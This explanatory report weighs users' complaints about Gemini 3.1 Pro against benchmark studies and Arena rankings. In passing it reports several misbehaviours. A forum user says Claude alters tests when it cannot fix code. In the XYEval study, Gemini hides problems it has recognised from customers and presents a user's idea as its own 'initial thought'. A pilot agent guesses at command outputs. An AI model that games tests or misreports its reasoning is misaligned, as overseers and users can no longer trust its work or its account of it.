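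Peters divided his work in a similar way. He thought Google had "the best raw AI engine", and his company used it to analyse images and research long documents. He used Claude for reports, spreadsheets and presentations, and Claude Code or Codex for work on existing codebases. Part of his complaint was about the app rather than the model. Claude could produce a finished slide deck or a spreadsheet with working formulas, while the Gemini app could only reply in its chat window with text, pictures or music.

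Some experienced users saw no such gap. On Hacker News, a user called WarmWash switched between Gemini and Opus 4.6 in Antigravity, found both did what was asked, and was puzzled that people so insistently called Gemini awful. Another said Gemini's loops almost always ended if the user interrupted and told it to continue, and that Claude had a worse habit of altering the tests when it could not fix the code. Eleanor Berger found 3.1 Pro "definitely very smart" and better at calling tools than earlier Gemini models, but she disliked its "weird taste in coding", which she thought she might get used to.

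### Overloaded servers and other launch faults

Berger complained that Google had "really messed up" the launch and that most people had been able to try little beyond single questions in the app. She needed some time to complete a long coding job without constant errors and rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use. This may partly explain the early praise for one-shot answers, since many people could do little else with the model.

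On launch day, Willison waited 104 seconds for a reply to the word "hi", and several of his other tests failed with messages about high demand. He assumed these were temporary launch problems. But a paying subscriber complained on Google's forum of constant "no capacity" errors and could not get the model to say hello in Gemini CLI for several days. The high-demand error was back on 7 May, eleven weeks after the launch, when APIYI's *gemini-3.1-pro-preview text/multimodal* (2026), a notice from a company that resells access to AI models, warned customers about it.

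Two forum threads indicate that the failures came from Google's service and not from the quality of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first concerns Cursor, another company's code editor that offers several developers' models. Users reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro "Unable to reach model provider"* that Gemini failed while the other models worked, which points to Google and not to the editor. One of them thought this a pity, since the model was "actually really good". In Antigravity, Claude failed too. A subscriber to Google's top plan posted an error message in *[Bug] Antigravity Agent Terminated* about a lack of capacity for Opus 4.6, and another user said that Anthropic's own website was working normally.

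The software around the model also had faults. Typebulb complained that Gemini CLI was unreliable, and Peters listed known bugs in Antigravity, including endless loops and forgetting uploaded documents. According to Android Central's *Google Antigravity's rate limits are changing amid 'incredible' demand*, Google counted the "work done" by the agent, so a complicated job used more of the allowance than a simple one. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore use up a subscriber's quota without finishing anything. The daily user who had moved most work to Claude reported being locked out until 11 March after what seemed like normal development.

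Google also withdrew the old model before everyone could rely on the new one. In *Gemini 3 Deprecated Before 3.1 Is Fully Rolled Out Across Devices*, a user called tensedLad complained that Gemini 3 had disappeared from Antigravity while 3.1 was still "coming soon" for many people. Google gave API developers until 9 March to switch, according to its forum notice, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. One developer replied that the new model had been unavailable no matter how often they tried. Sloan, who otherwise liked Gemini, called the sudden withdrawal "annoying and irresponsible", because a replacement with better scores may still be worse at something a program depends on.

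Some complaints are harder to attribute to either Google's servers or the model. Overload must explain most of a 104-second wait for a greeting, but the model was also slow by design. VentureBeat reported that its medium thinking level was similar to the old high, and that the new high, the default, behaved like a small version of Deep Think. Baudis's empty responses could have come from the servers or the model. The endless repetition of "Done." looks more like a fault of the model, since an overloaded server would normally return an error or nothing.

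### Warmth and everyday advice

People who used Gemini for conversation had a different complaint. TechRadar's *Google just upgraded Gemini again* (2026) quoted a user called IvanyaV, who accepted that the model had improved at logic and coding but thought it had lost its "soul". The user missed its empathy and creative flexibility, and called 3.1 Pro a regression for people who relied on Gemini for daily emotional support. TechRadar's senior AI editor tried the model briefly and noticed no obvious lack of empathy. This is weak evidence against the complaint, since a daily user may notice changes that a brief test would miss. The editor compared the reaction to the one OpenAI faced when it replaced the popular GPT-4o with GPT-5, which some users found robotic.

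A few others agreed with IvanyaV. In replies to the migration notice, one developer called 3.1 Pro "very boring" and said it kept inventing code. Another found it impressive but thought Gemini 3 had been "really something special". A user in Mowshowitz's collection, however, liked the new model's personality after a few messages and was considering switching to it because they disliked Opus 4.6's.

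Schwartz found more personality in 3.1 Pro than in its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. He asked both to play the operations chief of a supervillain who is building a base inside an iceberg that melts by 2% a month. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a dry list that didn't account for the melting. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in character, planned for the shrinking ice, and proposed a sauna to keep the minions from mutinying. Schwartz tested a comic role rather than emotional support, so he and IvanyaV may both be right.

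In Tom's Guide's *I tested Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Amanda Caswell gave both models the same seven everyday prompts and preferred Claude's answer on five. One prompt asked how to earn a side income within 60 days, starting with $2,000. Gemini suggested selling digital products, which would take longer to find buyers. Caswell found Claude's suggestion more realistic: offering a service that could bring in money sooner. She also preferred Claude's plan for a nine-year-old who would rather watch YouTube than do homework, because it put the relationship with the child first.

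Claude won five of Caswell's seven one-shot tasks. Gemini won when she asked how language models reason and when she asked for a warm way to decline an invitation. The second win is some evidence against a general loss of tact. The overall score is weak evidence because there was only one prompt of each kind and one judge, who knew which model was which. Still, Gemini's reputation for strong single answers came mainly from puzzles, code and drawings, and Caswell's results give little reason to extend it to practical advice.

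### Safety reporting

Critics also faulted Google's safety reporting. The model card summarised the results of tests for dangerous capabilities but gave few details, which Mowshowitz called "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be among the most capable in the world, though "way better than nothing". He was harsher about the updated Deep Think, which Google had released without any safety results. Google said its safety policy did not require them, but that it had done extra testing and would publish the results soon. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had missed the larger problem. He argued that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could already get similar abilities from existing models, so developers should test what a model can do with a large budget before they first release it.

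## Do controlled tests show the faults that users described?

Controlled tests support some of the complaints about Gemini 3.1 Pro, but several of the faults are just as common in its rivals. Gemini followed wrong suggestions more readily than Claude did, and it rewrote more code than a repair needed. It usually failed to ask for missing information, although most of the other models tested were worse at this. It came first in a test of long chains of edits, where the complaints would suggest a poor result.

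### Following a wrong suggestion

Some users said the model made bad assumptions and kept acting on them. The fullest test of a similar fault comes from the model's developer, Google DeepMind. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a user confidently points an AI agent in the wrong direction. The name refers to the "XY problem", in which someone asks about an attempted solution, X, when the real problem is Y. For example, a driver whose engine is rattling might ask how to install a louder stereo.

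The researchers took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each. For most benchmarks, an AI model wrote the suggestion after seeing the correct solution. The suggestion had to start with "I think" and sound confident. In a command-line task, it might name the wrong configuration file. The files, tools and grading stayed the same, and the user only offered an opinion, so the agent could ignore the suggestion and still solve the task.

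The relative drop is the share of the original score that the model loses:

relative drop = (original score − score with the suggestion) / original score

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67.4% (60 of 89 tasks) to 36.0% (32 tasks). This relative drop of 46.7% was the largest for any model on any of the six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped 9.1% and GPT-5.5 dropped 24.2%. The table gives each model's score without and with the suggestion, and the relative change. The last row gives a simple average of the six published drops.

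| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.4 → 36.0 (−46.7%) | 67.9 → 61.7 (−9.1%) | 76.5 → 58.0 (−24.2%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.8 → 37.2 (−30.8%) | 71.0 → 59.5 (−16.2%) | 57.5 → 48.0 (−16.5%) |
| MCP Atlas | 79.6 → 58.8 (−26.2%) | 80.0 → 75.2 (−6.0%) | 77.8 → 61.8 (−20.6%) |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 88.8 → 65.8 (−25.9%) | 89.2 → 79.2 (−11.2%) | 89.1 → 68.8 (−22.7%) |
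| Humanity's Last Exam | 46.8 → 41.5 (−11.2%) | 45.5 → 41.6 (−8.7%) | 45.4 → 38.2 (−15.9%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 → 68.8 (−10.9%) | 90.0 → 75.5 (−16.1%) | 80.5 → 64.0 (−20.5%) |
| Average drop | about 25% | about 11% | about 20% |

On SWE-bench Verified, however, Gemini had the smallest drop of the three, although Claude solved more tasks even with the bad advice. An agent working on these tasks can run the software's tests and discover that a suggested fix doesn't work. When told always to follow the suggestion, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of the tasks.

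The comparison with the two rivals is less even than the table suggests. Both were newer than the Claude and GPT models that Gemini 3.1 Pro was compared with at its release. They were also tested on only part of some benchmarks: 200 tasks from each version of SWE-bench, 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 tasks from MCP Atlas. With 100 tasks, chance alone can move a score by about eight points either way.

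In the Terminal-Bench test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the suggestions that misled it, whereas the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote those for Claude and GPT-5.5. This makes the comparison less reliable, because a model may be especially likely to accept its own suggestions. The percentages for Claude and GPT-5.5 also correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 81, not the stated 89, so the sets of tasks may have differed slightly.

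τ²-bench gives a cleaner comparison. Human experts designed its suggestions, and every model faced the same 278 tasks. An airline passenger, for example, might insist that upgrading to business class will solve the problem. Gemini's drop there was more than twice Claude's but only a little larger than GPT-5.5's. This fits the overall averages, so the contrast with Claude seems real, while the contrast with GPT-5.5 is small.

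Wu and colleagues also looked only at tasks that each model had solved without the suggestion. With the suggestion, Gemini failed 50.0% of these tasks on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 failed 27.4% and Claude failed 25.5%. Claude made up for most of these failures by solving other tasks it had previously failed. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between attempts, so the drop over all tasks is the fairer measure of the harm from the suggestion.

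These tests also put a wrong suggestion in every task, which no real user does. If one request in ten contained a wrong suggestion, Gemini's overall Terminal-Bench score would fall from 67.4% to about 64%.

### Why it followed the suggestions

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on some benchmarks when the researchers gave it a general warning that users might propose steps based on false beliefs and told it to evaluate every suggestion critically. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from 36.0% to 55.1%, recovering about three-fifths of the loss. On τ²-bench, it recovered about two-fifths. The warning made no real difference on SWE-bench Verified, where the score went from 68.8% to 68.6%.

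A second instruction quoted the exact suggestion and told the model to ignore it. Gemini then scored 65.2% on Terminal-Bench, almost its original result, so it could still do the tasks. But a developer can't write such an instruction without already knowing which of the user's ideas is wrong.

The simulated customers in τ²-bench normally backed down as soon as the agent objected. In a harder version, they backed down only after a full explanation. Gemini's drop grew from 47.6% to 52.4% on airline tasks, from 30.9% to 32.0% on retail tasks and from 2.7% to 4.5% on telecoms tasks. That is only five more failures across the 278 tasks, so the customers' original suggestion caused nearly all of the drop. Telling the agent to expect insistence and defend its reasoning reduced the airline drop to 28.6% and the retail drop to 16.5%, though the telecoms drop grew slightly. Results for this version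 cover only Gemini models, so they don't show whether rivals handle demanding customers better.

In one of these conversations, a customer wanted to change some T-shirts in an order to purple, then proposed cancelling the order instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro cancelled it and arranged a refund of $2,772.44, despite the instruction to resist such suggestions. The customer had explicitly confirmed the cancellation, so some people would call this good service rather than a fault.

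The researchers used an AI judge to study records of the agents' reasoning and actions. In τ²-bench, the Gemini models recognised the problem in their private reasoning in about 92% of conversations on average. But in 23% of the conversations where Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it, the model never told the customer. The judge also classified the cases in which a model gave in. In 53.5% of its cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the suggestion without examining it, and in 23.6% it let the user override the rules it had to follow. Claude let the user override the rules in 7.1% of its cases, and GPT-5.5 in none.

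The agents that failed programming tasks usually accepted the bad suggestion early, and sometimes they then treated it as their own idea. After a user proposed a change to a Python library, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the same change as "my initial thought". A programmer reading that might think the model had reached the conclusion independently.

XYEval supports the complaint about bad assumptions, but not the complaint that Gemini ignored instructions. The model's weakness in these tests was deferring to users too easily.

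### Acting before asking or checking

Users also complained that the model started coding when it should have asked for more information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task. For example, a specification might omit what a program should return when it can't read its input. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing facts.

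Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84.7% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 5.3% when it had to ask for the missing facts. The other models' scores also fell sharply, from 69.1% to 9.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 67.3% to 2.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 67.3% to 1.3% for GPT-5.4.

Gemini obtained 36.2% of the missing facts, the highest share of the four models. A low pass rate would still be expected, because an agent passed only if it resolved every gap. If a task has four gaps and the model has a 36.2% chance of resolving each, it would resolve all four in 0.362⁴, or about 2%, of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be about 5%, close to the actual result.

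Trinh and colleagues gave each model a combined score based on the share of missing facts it obtained and the share of its questions that were relevant, so that a model could not score well by asking about everything. Gemini had the best combined score on software tasks, with 41.1%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-5.4 and 29.9% for Opus 4.6. Opus obtained almost as many facts as Gemini but asked many more irrelevant questions. On database tasks, Opus led Gemini by 57.5% to 44.5% because Gemini asked more irrelevant questions.

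A second test supports the same conclusion. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models 419 incomplete programming requests and 80 complete ones, and let them ask up to five questions about each. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for 31.8% of the important missing details, roughly twice GPT-5.5's 15.1%. Its combined score was 37.1%, compared with 24.1% for GPT-5.5 and 23.1% for Grok 4.5. The study included no Claude model and ran all the models at low reasoning effort, which is not Gemini's default.

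The users who said Gemini didn't ask enough questions were therefore right, but the same complaint applies at least as much to the GPT models. Both studies told the agents clearly that they could ask questions. Neither study tested Gemini's own products, which might have encouraged questions less.

Gemini was also cautious in a test where acting too soon could do permanent harm. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on requests such as cancelling a named passenger's flight reservation. The search showed one matching reservation but reported that there were two. A careful agent would open the second reservation or ask which one the user meant. In more than half of their runs, 23 of the models went ahead with the action. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the second reservation in every run and almost never went ahead with the action.

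Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro could be hasty with computer commands. The technical report *GitSwarm* (2026) describes pilot runs of a system in which AI workers contribute to a shared code repository. Gemini often sent a whole sequence of commands at once, sometimes guessing the output of earlier ones. If the command to create a separate branch failed, the later commands still ran and saved the work in the wrong place. The engineers told Gemini to wait for each result and changed the harness to stop after a failure. This behavior closely matches the "headlong" model users described, but the engineers did not report how often it happened or whether other models did the same.

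The two results are compatible because in the reservation test a search result indicated a problem before Gemini acted, whereas in the pilot runs Gemini did not wait to see whether there was one.

### Changing too much

Lukes worried about unrequested changes to large codebases. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured unnecessary changes on a much smaller scale. They put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. Because they had inserted the bugs themselves, they knew the smallest possible repair for each function. Half of these repairs changed a single token, such as a number or a comparison sign.

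The researchers scored each repair by counting the tokens the model changed, as a share of the function, and subtracting the share that the smallest repair required. A score of zero means the model changed nothing unnecessarily. They also asked three experienced developers to compare pairs of working repairs. When the developers clearly preferred one repair for ease of review, the score matched their preference 94.8% of the time.

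On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro made more than twice as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.6 (0.145 compared with 0.060), but much less than GPT-5.4 (0.395). It fixed 85.8% of the functions, compared with 91.2% for Opus and 72.3% for GPT-5.4. Users who switched from Claude could reasonably find that Gemini edits too much, while those who switched from GPT-5.4 might find it restrained.

All three models did better when asked to keep as much of the original code as possible. Gemini's score fell by 47%, to 0.077 (lower is better), while Opus's fell by 46% and GPT-5.4's by 43%. This is also a small test of following instructions, and Gemini did about as well as its rivals. The share of its repairs that passed the tests also rose slightly, to 87.7%.

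The functions averaged only about ten lines, so the study can't show whether Gemini would edit unrelated files in a large project. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied changes that 18 models made to real software in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. They undid each block of changes one at a time and reran the tests to see whether the repair still worked. On SWE-bench Verified, only three models left significantly more unnecessary code than human developers did: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. This suggests a tendency in the Gemini family, but the three models are smaller and newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result doesn't show that 3.1 Pro shared it.

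Users also reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro damaged files while editing them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models for this fault on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting records, computer code and sheet music. Each change came with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by category, then merge them again in date order. If it made no mistakes, the final document would match the original.

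After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents had an average similarity score of 80.9%. Opus 4.6 scored 73.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% and the other 16 models scored lower. Gemini also led at every earlier stage. But it preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields, so a user would still need to check its work.

This is good evidence that Gemini could carry out a complicated edit without losing much of the content. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about code diffs, because Gemini wrote out each complete file and used no editing tools. The researchers repeated the test with tools, but only on four GPT models, all of which did worse than they had without tools. If Gemini had a similar problem, it could have done well in this test and still damaged files in a programming tool.

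### Guessing at facts

Hallucination, a known fault of Gemini 3 Pro, is considerably less frequent in Gemini 3.1 Pro. AA-Omniscience, the factual test mentioned earlier, allows a model to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis takes the questions that the model did not answer correctly and calculates the hallucination rate as the percentage it answered wrongly instead of declining.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) reported that, at launch, the model guessed 88% of the time when it didn't know an answer, even though it answered more questions correctly than any rival. Artificial Analysis found that this rate had fallen to 50% in Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy stayed about the same at 53%.

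Wrong answers made up a much smaller share of all responses than either hallucination rate. At 53% accuracy, a model fails to answer 47 of every 100 questions correctly. With an 88% hallucination rate, about 41 of those would be wrong answers and 6 would be refusals. With a 50% rate, there would be about 23 or 24 of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore gave roughly 17 or 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, with no noticeable gain in accuracy.

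This improvement matters to people who rely on the model for research, because they know to look elsewhere after a refusal but may not after a wrong answer. Someone who mostly asks questions the model can answer correctly would see little difference. Gemini still guessed half the time when it couldn't give the right answer, so the improvement doesn't rule out one developer's complaint that 3.1 Pro kept inventing code.

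### Complaints without a direct measurement

The general complaint that Gemini ignored instructions is hard to assess. Mowshowitz quoted one user who called it "inobedient and shameless", like its predecessor. Gemini followed the request to preserve code, but that was a single instruction in a short task. None of the studies above tested whether it followed a long list of requirements, or kept following them after hours of work.

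Gemini's consistency is also uncertain. It behaved the same way in repeated runs of the reservation test, but that test covers only one kind of decision. According to Mowshowitz, Google's own safety testers reported strong results on some machine-learning research tasks but judged the model too inconsistent to reach a new warning level. Most of the other studies used one attempt per task, or counted a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded, so they can't show how often Gemini would repeat a success.

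The document-editing test involved many steps, but each was a fresh request rather than part of a continuing conversation. The τ²-bench tests used conversations, but only about short customer-service problems. Neither covers a programming session in which the user changes direction several times.

Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 114 output tokens per second, which made it one of the fastest of the ten leading models on its index. But users complained that the model was slow to begin responding, and output speed doesn't measure that delay.

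Only users' reports support the complaints about empty replies, thousands of tokens of "Done.", outbursts of existential dread, stale language and the loss of warmth. A test of the first three would need to send the model many ordinary requests and count the failures, because a benchmark of a few hundred tasks could easily miss a rare fault. If one request in 1,000 failed, a 200-task benchmark would have an 82% chance of missing the fault, but software that handles 10,000 requests a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

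## How far can users' verdicts be trusted?

When people compared short answers without knowing which model wrote them, they liked Gemini 3.1 Pro about as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini did clearly worse when Arena randomly assigned models to longer jobs with tools, so the complaints about long jobs are well supported. The broader verdict that Gemini was disappointing is harder to defend, because many people who gave it knew the model's name, had tried it only briefly and were used to something else.

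### Blind votes on Arena

CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of Arena's text leaderboard from March 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro third with a rating of 1493, from about 15,000 votes. Opus 4.6 holds the top two places, at 1502 with extended reasoning and 1501 without. Gemini would be expected to beat the higher-rated version 48.7% of the time.

Each rating has a margin of error of six points either way. The margin for the difference between two ratings is about 8.5 points, so the true gap was probably between zero and 18 points. Even with an 18-point deficit, Gemini would win 47% of the time.

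The results of these votes are very different from those of GDPval-AA, the test of professional documents on which Gemini 3.1 Pro did so badly. The table shows the share of comparisons Gemini would be expected to win on each.

| Opponent | Arena text votes | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 67% |

Arena's voters slightly preferred Gemini's answers to Sonnet 4.6's, whereas the GDPval-AA judge strongly preferred Sonnet's work. Sonnet also won five of seven everyday prompts in Amanda Caswell's review for Tom's Guide. That result is still consistent with the voters' preference, because if Gemini won 54% of such comparisons, Sonnet would win at least five out of seven about 17% of the time.

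The voters could also hardly tell Gemini 3.1 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro, probably because both models could already handle most of what they asked. This supports the users who tried the new model and noticed no change, even though its ARC-AGI-2 score had more than doubled. In November 2025, Arena classed about a third of its prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). A model could therefore become much better at research physics and win almost no extra votes on the other prompts.

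### From votes to ratings

Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each model a strength, β. The chance that model A beats model B is then:

β(A) / (β(A) + β(B))

Arena assigns each model a strength, choosing the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats model C by the same margin. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, so A is 2.25 times as strong as C. A should therefore win 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of votes between A and C, even if the two have never been compared. On the rating scale, a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points.

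Arena estimates the margins of error by drawing 1,000 random samples from its votes and refitting the ratings to each. The margins are wide wherever votes are scarce. In Japanese, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1537 from only 165 votes, with a margin of almost 53 points, according to copies of Arena's category tables on AITNT News (2026). In creative writing, it scored 1489 from about 2,700 votes, with a margin of 12 (AITNT News, 2026). It was seven points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro there too, well within the margins.

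Arena discards some votes before fitting the ratings, such as those from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns and those where an answer revealed which model wrote it. (Whether developers can manipulate the rankings in other ways is a separate question, which belongs with the evidence on training for tests.)

Hiding the models' names does not remove every bias. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model conversations into battles between two randomly chosen models. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a correction for each bias when it began counting these votes in May.

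The second bias matters for people switching to Gemini. If someone has been talking to Claude, a new Claude model has an advantage over Gemini in the next turn, even when the person doesn't know which model is which. Arena didn't say how large the effect is or what causes it. Perhaps a model from the same family continues more naturally from the style and assumptions of the earlier answers.

### What a short comparison leaves out

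Arena voters judge the answer on the screen and may never run the code, check the facts or send the letter, so errors that appear later don't affect their votes. Price doesn't affect the votes either, although it was one of Gemini's main attractions for many users.

The type of request also changes the ranking. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked seventh in coding on Arena soon after the launch. Programmers wrote a large share of the complaints about the model, so its coding rank is more relevant to those complaints than its third place for text in general.

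The text leaderboard has since become a poor guide to progress on longer work. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Opus 4.6 seventh at 1503, one point ahead of Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2. On the same day, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents by their performance in real coding sessions, placed Fable 5.2 first by 107 points and Opus 4.6 outside the top 15. The two indexes use different scales, but the order alone shows that short chats can fail to reveal large differences in how models handle longer work.

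### One ranking for many users

A 49% share of wins could mean that every voter finds Gemini and Opus almost equally good, or that half of them nearly always choose Gemini and the other half Opus. In the second case, the overall rating wouldn't help any particular person choose between them.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, examined how much individuals differ. They used a public set of Arena votes from 2023 and kept only the 115 people, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models from each person's votes alone and compared each ranking with the overall one using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

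The correlation averaged 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method and was below 0.1 for 57% of the users. With Elo ratings, it averaged 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

The votes are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Users averaged 59 queries each, and the data covered 20 models. Each vote compares two models, so a user who saw all 20 would have seen each one about six times. A model that would win half its battles in the long run could easily win two or four out of six, and its measured win rate would typically be off by about 20 percentage points.

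A simple calculation shows what this does to the correlation. Suppose all 115 people had exactly the same tastes, and the models' true win rates typically differed from the average by 15 points. With 20 points of random error in each person's results, the expected correlation between a personal ranking and the true one would be about:

15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6

Even if users agreed completely about the models, they would therefore appear to disagree substantially. The observed Elo figure of 0.43 is lower than 0.6, so users' tastes may really differ, but the 15-point spread is only an assumption.

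The much lower Bradley–Terry figure probably comes largely from the method. Both calculations use the same people and votes, so people's tastes can't explain the difference. Bradley–Terry estimates become unstable with so few votes. If a user voted for a model in all three of its battles, for example, the strength that best fits those votes is infinite. Each person's Elo ratings used only that person's votes and started every model at the same value, so they contained no information about what other people preferred. This counts against Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that Elo smooths each person's preferences towards the average.

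The study does have some evidence that tastes differ predictably. A program given the topics and writing style of a person's queries predicted that person's Elo ratings with 35% less error than assuming average preferences did, and their Bradley–Terry ratings with 12% less. But the test group had only 18 users, and the researchers had also used them to choose the program's design, which tends to inflate such results.

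Individual taste may matter more now than it did in 2023. The models in the old data ranged from GPT-4 to small systems that often produced nonsense, so most people could agree on many comparisons. When the leading models are within ten points of each other, a preference for shorter answers or a different tone could easily decide which one someone likes best.

### Verdicts from people who know the name

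The reports that Mowshowitz collected and those on forums also don't come from a representative sample of Gemini's users. Mowshowitz's readers include many programmers who already pay for a rival, and people often visit a support forum because something has broken. We can't learn much from either group about someone who uses the app to translate a letter. But these writers do a great deal of agentic programming, so their reports on it are reasonably reliable.

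Brief trials are another weakness. If someone compares two equally good models on five tasks, one or the other will win at least four of them 37.5% of the time by chance. Many people would consider a 4–1 result decisive and post about it.

Habit can make a fair comparison difficult even in a longer trial. A programmer who has used Claude for a year may have learned how much detail to give it and written a file of standing instructions to prevent its usual mistakes. Gemini is then tested with instructions written for another model's faults. The programmer's poor results in the first week are real, but they may improve with different instructions.

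Users' expectations of the brand could also have influenced their verdicts. At least one of Mowshowitz's respondents gave the new model low priority because earlier versions of Gemini had disappointed them. Someone who expects a model to get stuck may notice every loop and forget the jobs that went smoothly. How much this affected opinions of Gemini 3.1 Pro is unknown. Comparing the blind votes with the named reviews doesn't measure the effect, because the voters mostly judged short answers while the reviewers often judged long jobs.

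Collecting more reports would reduce the random errors, since lucky trials would cancel out unlucky ones, but it would not correct for an expectation that most of the writers share.

### Developers misjudging their own speed

Even experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of about five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

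The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

This study compared working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't show that people misjudge which of two models is better. If they overestimate both by the same amount, their preference will still be correct. But the errors may not be equal. A model that produces code at once and leaves an hour of repairs might feel faster than one that thinks for five minutes and gets it right.

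The 19% slowdown is out of date. METR began another trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought the real benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful.

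Self-selection therefore distorted even a trial that assigned the tools at random, because people could still choose whether to join and which tasks to submit. People who post online also choose which model to use, what to use it for and whether to report the result.

### Why the number of users proves little

Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, but that figure doesn't show how many people chose 3.1 Pro or what they thought of it. It covers every model in the app, including the smaller and faster ones, and a monthly user may have opened the app only once that month.

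Google can also put its models in front of people who didn't seek them out. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reported that Google had put the earlier Gemini 3 Pro into services with more than 2 billion monthly users. Anthropic has no search engine or phone operating system that would let it do the same. Many people may use Gemini because it is free and already on their phone.

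Low use among programmers is equally hard to interpret. A developer might avoid Gemini because it edits files badly, because its servers were overloaded in February, or because an employer pays for Claude. The most useful adoption figures would come from a product that offers several models at the same price and with the same tools. If people tried Gemini there on a few jobs and then stopped choosing it, that would be better evidence of dissatisfaction than any app's total number of users.

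### Measuring agents during real work

In June 2026, Arena introduced a different kind of ranking, Agent Arena, in which people use an AI agent for their own tasks. The agent can run commands, search the web and write files. Arena (2026) reported 160,480 tasks in one week. The average session had about 16.5 tool calls, and about a third of sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens in the model's context. These sessions are much closer to the work that programmers complained about than a single chat answer is.

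Arena chooses the model for each session at random, so difficult jobs and impatient users should be spread fairly evenly among the models, unlike in online reviews. Every model also uses the same harness. Faults in Gemini CLI or Antigravity therefore can't affect the result, though the shared harness may suit some models better than others.

The original ranking combined five signals:

- Confirmed success: whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure.
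- Praise and complaints: whether the user's messages contained more of one or the other.
- Steerability: whether the agent fixed a mistake to the user's satisfaction after a correction.
- Bash recovery: how many further commands the agent needed after making an error on the command line.
- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena calculates the model's net improvement:

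average result with this model − average result across all models

It then averages the five figures. Arena published the first ranking with the announcement. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ninth of 18 entries at +1.4%, behind GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting (+8.9%), Opus 4.6 (+8.1%) and Sonnet 4.6 (+4.6%). In the text votes three months earlier, Gemini had been slightly ahead of both Sonnet 4.6 and that version of GPT-5.4.

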